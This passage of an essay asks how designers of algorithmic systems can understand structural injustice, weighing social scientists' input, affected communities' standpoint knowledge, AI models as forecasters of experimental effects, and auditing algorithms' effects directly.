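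Davies and colleagues also explain why the company that trains a model should not leave such problems to its customers. Each customer would have to find and correct the biases separately, and the careful ones would pay for work that less scrupulous competitors skipped.

In *Field Theory* (2026), the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, says her field can find the history behind things that seem unprecedented, trace connections across scales, and put the people most affected at the centre. A credit score, for example, affects housing and jobs as well as loans, so someone who studies only lending will miss many of its other effects. Nelson warns that social scientists who wait until AI systems are entrenched will only be able to document the consequences.

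The Scholars Strategy Network, an American organisation that brings research to policymakers, says developers build most AI systems without meaningful input from social scientists or the communities the systems harm. COSSA (2024), which lobbies for American social science, published an essay calling for teams in which social scientists and engineers work as equals. Both organisations have an interest in giving social scientists a larger role, so it helps to look at the mistakes social scientists are supposed to prevent.

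### Five errors of abstraction

Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. Modern software would be impossible without this practice, called abstraction. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that abstraction misleads people who want to make software fair, because fairness is a property of a whole court or workplace, not of the program inside it. They describe five errors, which they call traps.

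The framing trap is the mistake of evaluating too small a part of a system. Many American courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, and a judge sees the score before deciding on release. Suppose a tool recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow every recommendation to detain, but they overrule one in ten recommendations to release members of group A and three in ten for group B. The court then releases 54 of every 100 defendants in group A and 42 in group B, although the tool treated the groups identically. A vendor's guarantee about the tool is therefore little evidence of how the court treats defendants unless someone has studied how judges use the recommendations.

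The portability trap is the assumption that a tool that works in one place will work in another. Selbst and colleagues cite anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how they paid for electricity. Even two courts in the same country may differ enough that a tool designed to be fair in one is unfair in the other, which matters to any public body that buys off-the-shelf software.

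Some researchers fall into the formalism trap of expecting a formula to capture what fairness means. An employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, but firing her for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same, so a fairness metric based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases. Mathematics also cannot determine which errors matter most. An employer who wrongly shortlists someone loses an hour on an interview, but a court that wrongly labels someone dangerous may keep that person in jail.

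A new tool can also change the people who use it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Judges sentence people for several reasons, including rehabilitation, deterrence and confining those who are dangerous. A risk score measures only dangerousness. Judges who see one in every case may come to give dangerousness more weight and rehabilitation less, and this shift would not show up in the model's error rates.

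Finally, designers fall into the solutionism trap when they never ask whether to build the tool. Selbst and colleagues wonder whether "failure to appear" in court is a proxy for being poor. If defendants miss hearings because they cannot afford the journey or the time off work, a court might achieve more by paying their bus fares than by buying a better risk score.

The paper relies on examples and earlier studies of technology, and it doesn't measure how often teams make these errors. An attentive engineer could avoid some of them without help. But Selbst and colleagues' remedy is to treat the system as including at least one social element as well as the software, and choosing that element well takes knowledge of the institution. They also observe that developers often choose what a model will predict more or less by accident, based on the data they can get. The hospital product fits this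 description, since insurers' claims were available and records of health were harder to assemble, though the company's actual reasons are unknown.

### Social scientists inside the project

A social scientist who joins a project early can question the target variable while it is still easy to change. Some evidence suggests that mixed teams pay more attention to society. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, collected 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications. They trained a classifier to flag sentences that expressed ethical values or social concerns. It flagged 20.9 per cent of sentences in papers by teams that combined computer scientists with social scientists or humanities scholars, against 7.8 per cent for teams of computer scientists alone. The main research question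 concerned society in 35 per cent of the mixed teams' papers and 8 per cent of those by computer scientists alone.

But the mixed teams' share of all such sentences fell from 25.7 per cent in 2014 to 3.8 per cent in 2024, partly because they wrote a smaller share of the papers. Over the same period, the share from computer scientists working alone rose from 49.0 to 71.2 per cent. Markus and colleagues suggest that norms in computer science may have changed, or that the field has moved from basic methods to applications.

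None of this shows that the social scientists contributed structural knowledge. Computer scientists who already care about social questions may be the ones who seek such colleagues. The classifier's criteria are also broad. It counts a remark that hate-speech detectors are too unreliable for practical use, even if the paper doesn't consider who is harmed by their mistakes. Much work in companies and government never appears in public papers.

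Knowledge can be lost even when a project includes a social scientist. As de Troya et al. (2025) point out, passing information between disciplines that work separately is itself a kind of abstraction, and it can remove nuance that matters for social problems. For example, a sociologist's account of why some patients distrust doctors might enter a hospital's model as a count of missed appointments, which would not distinguish patients who distrust doctors from those who had no bus to take.

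It also matters which organisation employs the social scientist. Davies and colleagues assign questions about a particular use to the deployer, the organisation that applies the model. Their example is a filter that edits photos before people post them. Where thinness or light skin carries status, the filter may slim or lighten faces and so reinforce that standard. The company that trained the underlying model may not know the filter exists. Similarly, a city's housing office can be expected to know the city's waiting lists, while the maker of a tenant-screening score cannot.

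According to Davies and colleagues, a team of social scientists and machine-learning experts at Facebook and Instagram found that simple changes to the recommendation algorithms could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health. The changes also reduced advertising revenue. The company never adopted them at scale, and it closed the teams that had done the research. Researchers still dispute how much social media harms teenagers, as Davies and colleagues partly acknowledge. But if their account is right, knowing how to reduce the harm was not enough to get the changes adopted at scale.

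Social scientists rarely help to build the system itself. *More-than-Human Mediation* (2025), an article about those who do help make environmental AI systems, notes that people have mostly seen social scientists' contribution as legal and ethical guidance or as critique based on observation. Davies and colleagues concede that joint work is slow and expensive and can pull a project in competing directions. Career incentives also discourage it, because universities tend to reward social scientists for journal articles and AI researchers for conference papers. Davies and colleagues suggest that conferences let authors publish the same work later in a journal, and that funders pay for sabbaticals in the other field.

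### Whether AI scientists want the help

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) reports a survey of 2,199 researchers in the United States who had published on AI. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), they rated their own likelihood of using insights from social science in their AI work at 3.7 on average, and that of "most AI scientists" at 3.1. Bao attributes much of the difference to specialists in AI ethics, and respondents may also have overestimated their own likelihood.

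The best predictor of scientists' own willingness to work with social scientists was how far they agreed that social science is as rigorous as other sciences. Average agreement was moderate, at 3.3 out of 5. Scientists who felt responsible for how others use their discoveries were also more willing. Perceiving greater risks from AI made no difference to scientists' own willingness, so alarming AI scientists about their work may not make them more willing to work with social scientists.

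Bao also tested a direct appeal. Some respondents read a short article headed "We should collaborate with social scientists", which appeared to come from a machine-learning journal. Others read a version headed "AI scientists should collaborate with us", which appeared to come from a journal of human behaviour. Two comparison groups read about gene-edited crops or read nothing. Neither appeal changed how likely the scientists thought they were to use social science, and the appeal from outside the field slightly lowered their expectations of their colleagues. The test was weak because the text was only two short paragraphs and about a third of readers could not identify which journal it came from.

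A larger survey, of 4,260 AI researchers worldwide in 2024, found a similar gap between concern and practice. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reports that these researchers want AI to reflect human values but don't pay attention to social science research. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that a large majority worried that AI would harm some people more than others, and almost all thought regulators should consider its effects on different groups. But when asked to name their greatest worry, only 4.5 per cent mentioned bias and 3.8 per cent inequality.

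Only about 5 per cent of the researchers invited to the UCL survey completed it, and those who did may care more than most about social questions. Both surveys sampled people who had written research papers, so they provide little evidence about the administrators who buy and run algorithmic systems. Many researchers care about unequal effects but don't regard social science as the place to learn about them, so indifference doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, at least among researchers.

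### Outside review and teaching

Outside reviewers don't depend on a project's managers for their jobs, and those who have examined many systems may recognise a mistake they have seen before. But they know the project mainly through what its team tells them. A reviewer who read that the hospital software predicted "health risk" would have had little reason to object, though knowing that it predicted spending might have led them to ask whether equally sick people cost the same.

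Experience with impact statements suggests that this is a serious weakness. Major AI conferences now ask authors to describe the ethical or social effects of their research. Markus and colleagues summarise several studies which found that authors often opt out or write very little, and that they dwell on benefits more than risks. Researchers who do theoretical work struggle to foresee distant consequences, and many computer scientists say they lack the training. The Ethics and Society Review, a scheme that began at Stanford University, has more leverage because it makes research funding depend on engagement with such questions. But a team that has to answer a reviewer's questions to get funding may still not know the relevant facts.

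Universities try to solve the problem earlier, by teaching engineers. A popular method is embedded ethics, in which philosophers and computer scientists add ethical exercises to technical courses. Ferdman and Ratti (2024), in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, quote its usual aims, which are that students learn to spot possible harms early in design, reduce them, weigh competing values and reason with concepts from moral philosophy. They criticize such courses for rarely specifying what students should be able to do afterwards, and for confusing the conduct of individual engineers with questions for society as a whole.

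Ferdman and Ratti use self-driving cars to explain the difference. A course can teach students that a car's software may be worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin, and an engineer who knows this can look for better training data. But people have to decide together, through institutions and policies, how self-driving traffic should work as a system and what roads it needs. Ferdman and Ratti think courses have neglected this political side.

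They propose to teach engineers "perspectival sensibilities", or educated ways of seeing a problem from a certain angle, and don't expect a short module to turn them into philosophers. That modest goal may suit structural injustice well. A good course could teach engineers to be suspicious of a proxy such as medical spending, but not how landlords in a particular city set deposits. Moral philosophy isn't a substitute for sociology, since a student can reason well about fairness and still not know how a housing market works.

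### AI models as forecasters

If social scientists are scarce and engineers have little time to learn, an AI model might supply the missing judgement. Models are cheap to consult, and they have become good at one part of social science, predicting the results of experiments.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In such an experiment, researchers might show people different messages and compare their answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues prompted GPT-4, by now an old model, to simulate how various Americans would respond to each version, and calculated the effects from the simulated answers. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt,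 Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, which equalled or beat human forecasters. This means the predictions tended to rise and fall with the real effects, but correlation doesn't measure whether they were the right size.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), the economist Eva Vivalt directly tested how well AI models predict the size of effects. Vivalt chose studies whose authors had registered their plans in advance and whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Vivalt gave the models the plans but no web access, and had them predict each effect. The effects were converted to standard deviations so that different outcomes could be compared. After quality checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

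The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered the 862 questions from papers released since May. Its errors compare with two simple rules as follows.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's squared error was about 39 per cent lower than that of the better rule, and its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Social scientists in the forecasting tournaments had struggled to beat rules of this kind, though on a different task. The models also gave a range for each effect, and these ranges were about as reliable as intended. They were wider for effects that were harder to predict, so a user could tell which forecasts to trust less.

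Developers can improve such predictions with more data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model further on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had not been trained on, its predictions were 26 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's.

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that simulated participants sometimes approximate human behaviour but are unreliable as replacements for people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns in its title that simulated answers can look real even if the model gets the effect of a treatment wrong. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) is the most relevant to structural injustice.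 It cites research in which models predicted the results of economic field experiments but had blind spots on gender, ethnicity and social norms. An administrator would most need help with these topics, though newer models may have narrowed the gaps.

Better models won't solve a deeper problem if developers test them only on experiments, because an experiment usually changes things for some people and leaves the surrounding structure alone. Suppose 150 households in Sandy's position are looking for homes in a city with 100 affordable flats, so that two in three succeed. Researchers pay the deposits of 15 households chosen at random, and all 15 find flats. The other 135 compete for the remaining 85, and 63 per cent succeed, so the experiment shows a benefit of 37 percentage points. If the city then pays everyone's deposit, there are still only 100 flats and 50 households still go without,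 so a model that forecast the experiment perfectly could still be wrong about the policy.

Algorithmic systems raise the same difficulty. When one landlord adopts a screening score, the tenants it rejects can apply elsewhere, but when every landlord adopts it, they may have nowhere else to apply. Of the 39 papers that Vivalt first collected, 37 used some form of randomised design. Good results on such a sample are evidence that models can predict how people respond to a change, but much weaker evidence that they can predict what happens when institutions and markets adjust to it. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the *Nature* study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, also cautions against treating a system that predicts human responses as one that understands people.

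Administrators could also use a model to list the groups that a system might harm. This takes very little effort and might lead them to ask a question that nobody had thought of. But forecasting tests don't measure whether such lists are accurate or complete. A current model would probably flag medical spending as a bad proxy for need, because the hospital study is famous. That would help a hospital about to repeat the mistake, but it wouldn't show that the model could find a bad proxy that nobody had yet written about.

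### What experts can offer if they forecast badly

Bringing in social scientists makes little sense if they are usually wrong, and tests of their judgment have had discouraging results. Teams with the same data reached different conclusions, and specialists forecast social change no better than simple rules did. Davies and colleagues expect social scientists to anticipate the effects of AI models, which seems similar to the forecasting they did badly in those tests.

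Still, social scientists can provide much of what a project needs without making a forecast. Selbst and colleagues point out that several common effects of new technology are well documented. For example, groups in an organisation often use a new tool to defend or extend their power. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians who were already in a power struggle began to argue over who could run the machine and interpret its results. An expert might not have known which side would win, but could have warned the hospitals against assuming that working relationships would stay the same. Similarly, someone who has studied courts can reject the assumption that judges will simply follow a score, without predicting how often they will depart from it.

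Choosing a better proxy requires even less foresight. Researchers already knew that the American health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. They disagreed about whether the cause was distance, distrust or doctors' stereotypes, but spending was a poor measure of need in any case. Anyone who knew the basic finding could have asked the developers to check their scores against patients' health.

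Social scientists can also point out what nobody knows. Selbst and colleagues argue that when a team lacks the information to model a social setting, its approximations are as likely to make matters worse as better. When the stakes are high, they think this is a reason to study what might happen before using the system. An administrator who learns that nobody knows how caseworkers will respond to a score has grounds to run a small trial or delay the system. This advice depends on the adviser being honest about uncertainty, and a consultant hired to approve a system may be reluctant to give it.

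The view is weaker on which social scientists to invite. Davies and colleagues draw on traditions such as post-structuralism and decolonial theory, which many economists would not consider a sound basis for prediction. Himmelreich and Lim think that economic theories of mortgages have helped to hide structural injustice. An agency that hires one adviser takes a side in these disputes, perhaps without knowing it. Hiring from several disciplines is a reasonable hedge, and teams that did so were more accurate in the forecasting tournaments, but somebody still has to decide what to do when the advisers disagree.

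Social scientists also have no special authority over the moral part of the question. A sociologist may be able to tell a housing office which applicants a screening score will move to the back of the queue. But whether those applicants have a just complaint depends on what the city owes them, and the applicants may have their own views about that.

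## The view that the people affected know the structure best

People who apply for social housing often know things that neither an engineer nor a visiting sociologist would think to ask about, such as which documents the office tends to lose, how landlords react when someone mentions a subsidy, and what a tenant gives up by taking a cheap flat two bus rides from work. Some philosophers and designers conclude that anyone who wants to understand structural injustice should begin with the people who live under it. They draw on standpoint theory, which holds that social position affects what people can know, and that disadvantaged people can be better placed to know how a society works.

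### What standpoint theory claims

In *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983), the political theorist Nancy Hartsock developed the idea from Marx's account of wage labour. In the market, a worker and an employer look like free equals who agree on a fair exchange, and someone who studies only their contract finds nothing wrong with it. Someone who follows them into the factory sees that the employer profits from the work and that the arrangement systematically disadvantages the worker. Hartsock thought that women's work, such as raising children, could likewise provide a vantage point for criticising male dominance.

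Hartsock argued that workers and women come to see all this only through analysis and political struggle, which is why she calls a standpoint "achieved rather than obvious". Ruling groups have the power to organise society around their own ideas, so those ideas are partly true. The worker does sell his labour in a market, for example, so the picture of a free exchange fits part of his experience. Sandy's case fits this account, since she shares the belief about suburbs that helps to price her out.

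Later writers use the same name for several different claims. *That's Above My Paygrade*, by the philosopher Emily Tilton (2024), separates them. One is that everyone's knowledge is partial and depends on their position. Another is that disadvantaged people are in some important respects better placed to know, perhaps because they have better evidence or more reason to look for it. Tilton suggests that someone who wants to know whether a philosophy department is sexist will probably get a more accurate answer from a woman who works there. Many standpoint theorists add that a critical understanding of the whole system takes work, and that not every disadvantaged person reaches it. Many also think that at least some research should start from disadvantaged people's lives.

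Alison Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, explains how the advantage could arise, using the example of Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a detective novel by Barbara Neely. Blanche fills in for a rich white family's usual help. The family talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she empties their rubbish and runs their errands. She can check what she learns with friends who know the white community from working for it. Her living depends on judging her employers correctly, and she has no stake in believing what they say about themselves. She is therefore better placed than the authorities to solve the novel's murder.

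Wylie's example from archaeology is better evidence than a novel, which can illustrate the mechanism but can't show how often it works. The people who brought neglected questions about gender into archaeology were mostly women, from the first cohorts in which women made up more than a fifth of archaeologists. Nearly half of those at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any link to feminism, so their social position seems to have mattered even without a worked-out political standpoint. But these women were trained archaeologists, so the case supports bringing different people into a profession more directly than it supports consulting people outside it. Bringing different people in may not be enough in engineering, where one experiment found that programmers' demographics made little difference to bias in their code.

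In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) thinks research that starts from disadvantaged lives is more likely to expose assumptions that all researchers share. When several teams repeat an experiment, they can catch assumptions that only some of them hold, but not those they all share. Harding cites the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who observed that women do most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work. The better women do this work, the less men notice that it is work. A researcher who starts from these women's daily lives will ask why the work falls to them and what this means for the economy and the state. Harding's claim is weaker than the slogan that the oppressed know best, because she says such lives supply problems and research agendas, "not the solutions". The answers may lie in the beliefs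 and activities of the people who make policy.

Harding thinks that people in any position can ask these questions, and she points out that Marx was not a factory worker. Other standpoint theorists hold that only members of a disadvantaged group can achieve its standpoint. Tilton objects that this gives privileged people an excuse for ignorance. An engineer could say that only disabled people can know what a benefits system does to them, and then make no attempt to find out. Wylie's later version of the theory, in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, is more plausible and more useful to designers. It holds that people's position affects what they know about particular problems, and that researchers have to find out which problems.

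### Why this knowledge may not reach designers

Even accurate knowledge can't help a designer who doesn't hear or believe it. In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker less credit than she deserves. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) gives the example of a court that trusts a well-paid professor in a suit more than a badly paid labourer. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people struggle to understand or explain an experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. In the 1960s, women who faced sexual harassment at work had no name for it, so others easily misunderstood or dismissed their complaints.

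People may also keep quiet because they expect a hostile hearing. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) include this "testimonial smothering" in their catalogue of epistemic wrongs in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*. A mother under investigation by a child-welfare agency might well say nothing about its software at a meeting the agency hosts.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy* that engineers without such knowledge can overlook bias even with good tools. They built a small hiring model from 120 invented applications with five features: teamwork, experience, willingness to work night shifts, gender and race. Then they ran SHAP, a popular method for estimating how much each feature contributed to each score. Willingness to work night shifts and experience mattered most,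 while gender and race contributed little. They think a technical team would probably conclude that the model had no significant gender or racial bias.

Someone who has tried to find childcare at midnight might ask who can agree to work nights, and whether the job requires it. Willingness to work nights could stand for having no small children to look after. Sandy would probably see this at once, but so would a good employment lawyer. Huang and colleagues mention that a postcode can similarly stand for race in the United States because of housing segregation, and that a team that doesn't know about the segregation can easily miss this. They say that technical experts tend in practice to share assumptions and ask the same questions, not that they could never know such things. The hiring data are invented, so the example can't show how often real teams make this mistake.

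Algorithmic systems can also hide the structure from the people who live under it. *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* (Symons and Alvarado, 2022) points out that opaque software can leave a borrower unable to understand a credit decision, or make it hard for a prisoner to appeal a parole decision. A patient whom the hospital software ranked too low would probably never have learned that it had ranked her. This weakens the view, because people can hardly be the best judges of a system they don't know exists.

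### A say in the target, and a power to refuse

If disadvantaged people are especially good at raising questions, designers need them early. A team that asks for comments only on a finished model has already chosen which question to build it around. Affected people should therefore help to define the problem and choose the target variable. If the developers of the hospital software had asked chronically ill patients what extra care was for, the patients would probably have talked about managing an illness rather than about next year's bills.

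Fricker's work suggests that inviting people to speak won't be enough, since listeners may not believe them. A city can also consult people but keep the decision for itself, as Amsterdam did with welfare recipients. Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"*, want communities to be able to pause or redirect a system before its harm spreads. They report that institutions often dismiss early warnings as anecdotal or emotional. *Participatory AI* (2025), which comes from the Scandinavian tradition of designing technology with its users, also accepts that participation may not be enough where power is very unequal. Communities then sometimes need ways to resist a system.

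Knowing how a system works doesn't by itself entitle anyone to stop it. A better argument for giving people a power to refuse is that designers will listen more carefully to people who can end a project, and that those people will be harmed by its mistakes. But the effect of a veto depends on who holds it. A planned block of flats affects the homeowners next door as well as people like Sandy who might live in it. If only the homeowners can refuse it, their veto helps to keep her out. An official therefore has to know who is at a disadvantage before deciding who should get a veto, and this takes some of the structural knowledge that the official hoped to get from the people affected.

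### What changed in three projects

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects from public documents. Many were in a few jurisdictions, and gaps in third-party corroboration were persistent. It is therefore worth asking what would have been different without each project.

In Austin, Texas, the organisation Measure ran a project called Communities in the Loop with the city and the Austin AI Alliance. About 409 residents took part in five meetings in 2025 and 2026. The organisers treated them as people whose closeness to harm qualified them to define oversight and accountability, rather than as survey respondents. Measure turned what the residents said into public briefs. According to Styles and colleagues, these briefs directly informed the city's recommendations on AI policy. But they write as the project's organisers, and they don't name a recommendation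 that the briefs changed or a system that the city changed.

Measure is now trying a related method with thirteen community organisations across the United States. An AI model drafts research documents for each organisation, beginning with a statement of the problem it wants to solve. Each organisation's team checks every draft for stereotypes, missing perspectives and invented facts, and the model revises it before the next step. This gives people a say at the stage where standpoint theory suggests they have most to offer, but the results are not yet complete.

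*Scaling the Queue* (2026) offers a clearer example of a changed objective. It describes software that helps New York City's Department of Buildings sort complaints. The software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that score well on an objective its designers set. Intake staff told the researchers they needed to be able to classify a complaint immediately, hold it for a batch, or escalate it. The researchers also spoke to tenant groups in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn, who distrusted opaque software and were frustrated that the city acknowledged complaints without any visible follow-up. After these conversations, the researchers made retaining housing units an explicit objective and recommended letting people who complain see an understandable explanation of how the software classified their case.

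This is close to the governance proposal, since an objective in reinforcement learning is much like a target variable. But the tenant groups complained mainly about what happens after the city receives a report. Better sorting might get an urgent case to an inspector sooner, but it can't make anyone repair a boiler. The project therefore addressed only the part of the tenants' complaints that a sorting system could accommodate.

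Something similar happened on a larger scale in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county began using software that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. It reported seeking the community's views at various meetings, including six specifically about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) compares the county's documents with research in which affected families challenged the premise of the tool. In the documents, the county counts service providers as a community and records that meetings discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data about families. But the documents never mention officials receiving, considering or rejecting the families' challenge.

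The county's 2024 evaluation instead examined the tool's accuracy and racial disparities in the calls it selected for further investigation. Both are worth measuring, but a parent who thinks the county should not score families at all cannot express that objection as an error rate. Officials may have considered the objection, but the documents don't show it, so nobody can check how they answered it.

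### Knowing the rules and knowing the causes

How much a person's testimony can establish depends on what it is about. Wylie quotes the philosopher Uma Narayan, who thinks that oppressed people know everyday life under oppression especially well but may lack a detailed analysis of its causes. Oppression often denies them the education and information they would need. Workers in Mexico's export factories, for example, know exactly how managers get more work out of them, but they may not know why the company moved the factory from West Virginia or whether it will move to Indonesia next.

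Sandy's knowledge has the same limits. She has learned from a difficult search how rules work in practice. She could tell a housing office that a three-month deposit shuts out people who can easily afford the monthly rent, and that the cheaper flats are useless without a car. But she can't learn from her search whether the shortage is mainly due to zoning, lending or a lack of non-profit building.

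Individuals also miss facts that can only be seen by comparing people. Lakisha knows that an employer didn't call her, but not that the same employer called Emily. Researchers needed an audit study to show that names made a difference. Similarly, no patient could have noticed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

Practical knowledge might still have helped prevent the hospital's mistake. A patient who skips appointments because she can't get time off work could have told the developers that her bills were a poor measure of her health. That would have been reason enough to doubt spending as a proxy. Her account alone would not have shown that the error fell more heavily on Black patients, since White patients might have said the same, but the developers could then have used their own data to test whether it did.

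People also pass through several institutions that researchers usually study one at a time. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that marginalised households face in combination the problems that researchers formulate in isolation. A tenant might explain that she lost a benefit because she missed an appointment, then fell behind with the rent, and then got a bad screening score because of the arrears. Three agencies may each have a record of only one step. She can't say how many other people have had the same experience, but a researcher who has heard her story knows which records to link.

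### Who gets asked

Members of a disadvantaged group often disagree. *Which Humans?* (2025) recommends that designers of child-welfare software involve caseworkers, foster families and young people in care. A parent may fear software that flags too many families, while a young person whose abuse went unnoticed may fear software that flags too few. No threshold for flagging families will satisfy both. Harding expects such conflicts. She says there is no typical woman's life and advises researchers to start from many different ones. This helps researchers collect questions, but an agency still has to choose one threshold.

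The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright proposes that a group's standpoint is whatever most of its members would vote for. He worries that if a standpoint is an achievement, highly educated people will decide who has achieved it. A vote would settle the threshold and be harder for a few academics to control. But a majority can outvote the worst-off people in its own group, and can share the beliefs that keep a structure in place, as Sandy does.

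Another philosopher, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, doubts that the people institutions consult can speak for those they don't. He distinguishes elite from non-elite members of oppressed groups, and institutions tend to consult the elite. Sometimes they consult nobody from the group. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports three workshops on fairness at Kiva, an organisation through which the public lends money to small borrowers around the world. All nine participants were Kiva employees, who represented borrowers, lenders and local lending partners according to their jobs. Some of them may know borrowers' problems well, but no borrower took part.

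*Co-Designing with Multiple Stakeholders and Datasets* (Annapureddy, 2025) describes a data tool about youth deviance that researchers developed with the city of Turin, the police, charities and social services. The tool reflects those institutions' priorities but is also meant to give community knowledge a central place. The list of partners doesn't include the young people whose behaviour the tool is about.

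*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* suggests a partial reply to Táíwò. Its argument supports seeking out evidence from oppressed people without fully deferring to their judgment, though it leaves open whether there are moral reasons to defer. Evidence about how a rule works doesn't have to come from a typical person. If an applicant who has a degree and chairs the tenants' association says that the housing office loses forms, an official can still check whether it does. But when she says what tenants want, it matters whether other tenants agree.

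Participation can also make people less typical. *The urban right to AI* (2026) reports a case study in which most participants modestly preferred a retrained model's outputs to the original's, but two people who joined after the workshops that set the criteria had no clear preference. Two people are too few to establish anything, but they raise the possibility that people who help design a system come to like it for reasons other users don't share.

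The sociologist Mona Sloane and her colleagues warn of "participation washing". As *ONION* (2025) summarises their argument, participation can be work, when people contribute labour; consultation, when they give opinions but decide nothing; or justice, when it aims to correct imbalances of power. An organisation may present work or consultation as justice. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes the danger that participatory methods will benefit designers at participants' expense and manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, collects similar warnings, including one about "participation without agency" when outsiders have already set the agenda.

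Explaining a structure is also work. Quaresmini and colleagues list "epistemic exploitation", in which disadvantaged people have to educate privileged ones without pay. A tenant who spends an evening explaining deposits to engineers may be the only person there who isn't paid. Organisers can pay her, tell her beforehand which decisions are still open, and publish their reasons when they reject her advice. A requirement to publish reasons would have obliged Allegheny County to answer the families' objection on the record. These steps cost money, so a public body with a fixed budget may consult fewer people.

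These remedies assume that organisers can identify the affected people. A city's housing score affects the people who apply there, but a general-purpose language model may affect people almost anywhere, through uses its developer never hears about. *ONION* describes research on a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much say people can have over large-scale models while power remains so unequal. *Which Humans?* adds that the desire to scale may conflict with community-centred solutions.

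The best reply is to involve people where an organisation uses the model for a particular purpose, for much the same reason that Davies and colleagues assign questions about that use to the deployer. A city that ranks housing applications with a general-purpose model can still ask applicants which criteria to use and whether to use the model at all. But neither the applicants nor the city can do much about how the developer trained the model. Also, if landlords, employers and lenders all use the same model and it slightly underrates the same people each time, each organisation may ask those people about its own decision, but none has much reason to ask about the combined effect.

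## The view that measuring effects can replace understanding causes

If a team can check how a system treats different groups and correct the problems it finds, it may not need a sociologist or a tenants' association. Himmelreich and Lim disagree, calling structural explanations "indispensable" for understanding and anticipating how AI leads to injustice. Yet the researchers in their main example found a racial bias and greatly reduced it without establishing why American medicine spends less on Black patients.

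### Inspecting an algorithm instead of a person

It is hard to find out why people decide as they do. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know his own reasons. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites eye-tracking research in which recruiters spent an average of six seconds on each CV. Nobody can repeat one of those decisions with a different name on the CV to test whether the name mattered.

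With an algorithm, an investigator can change one feature of an application, run the program again and compare the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what such a program will do by reading its code, but they think investigators don't need to. They distinguish the program that scores applicants from the one that learns from past cases how to score them. Before the learning starts, people have to choose the past cases, the outcome to predict and the information to use. If a company keeps records of these choices, an investigator can estimate how much each contributes to a gap between groups.

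Suppose a police force wants software to pick good recruits. If its developers choose arrests as the outcome, the software will rank applicants who are likely to make many arrests above those who would get on well with residents. A human recruiter could have the same preference without stating it, but the developers have to write it down. Or suppose an employer's software records which high school each applicant attended but not how well they did there. It will then underrate strong pupils from weak schools. Anyone who reads the list of inputs can spot the omission, and fixing it doesn't require a theory of why American schools are segregated.

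Measuring effects without understanding their causes could bring large gains. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on New York judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial, which found that an algorithm could in principle let the city jail 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime, though judges might not follow it. Black and Hispanic people make up nine in ten of the city's jail inmates, so they would benefit most, and nobody would first have to explain why their share is so high.

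This case for algorithms depends on access to the data and the program. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store both for examination, and they warn that without safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. Once investigators using their method have accounted for the choice of outcome, inputs and learning procedure, they attribute the rest of the gap between groups to differences that arose before anyone applied, such as badly funded schools. A court deciding whether an employer discriminated may reasonably stop there, but someone concerned with structural injustice is mostly interested in those earlier differences.

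### The repair of the hospital algorithm

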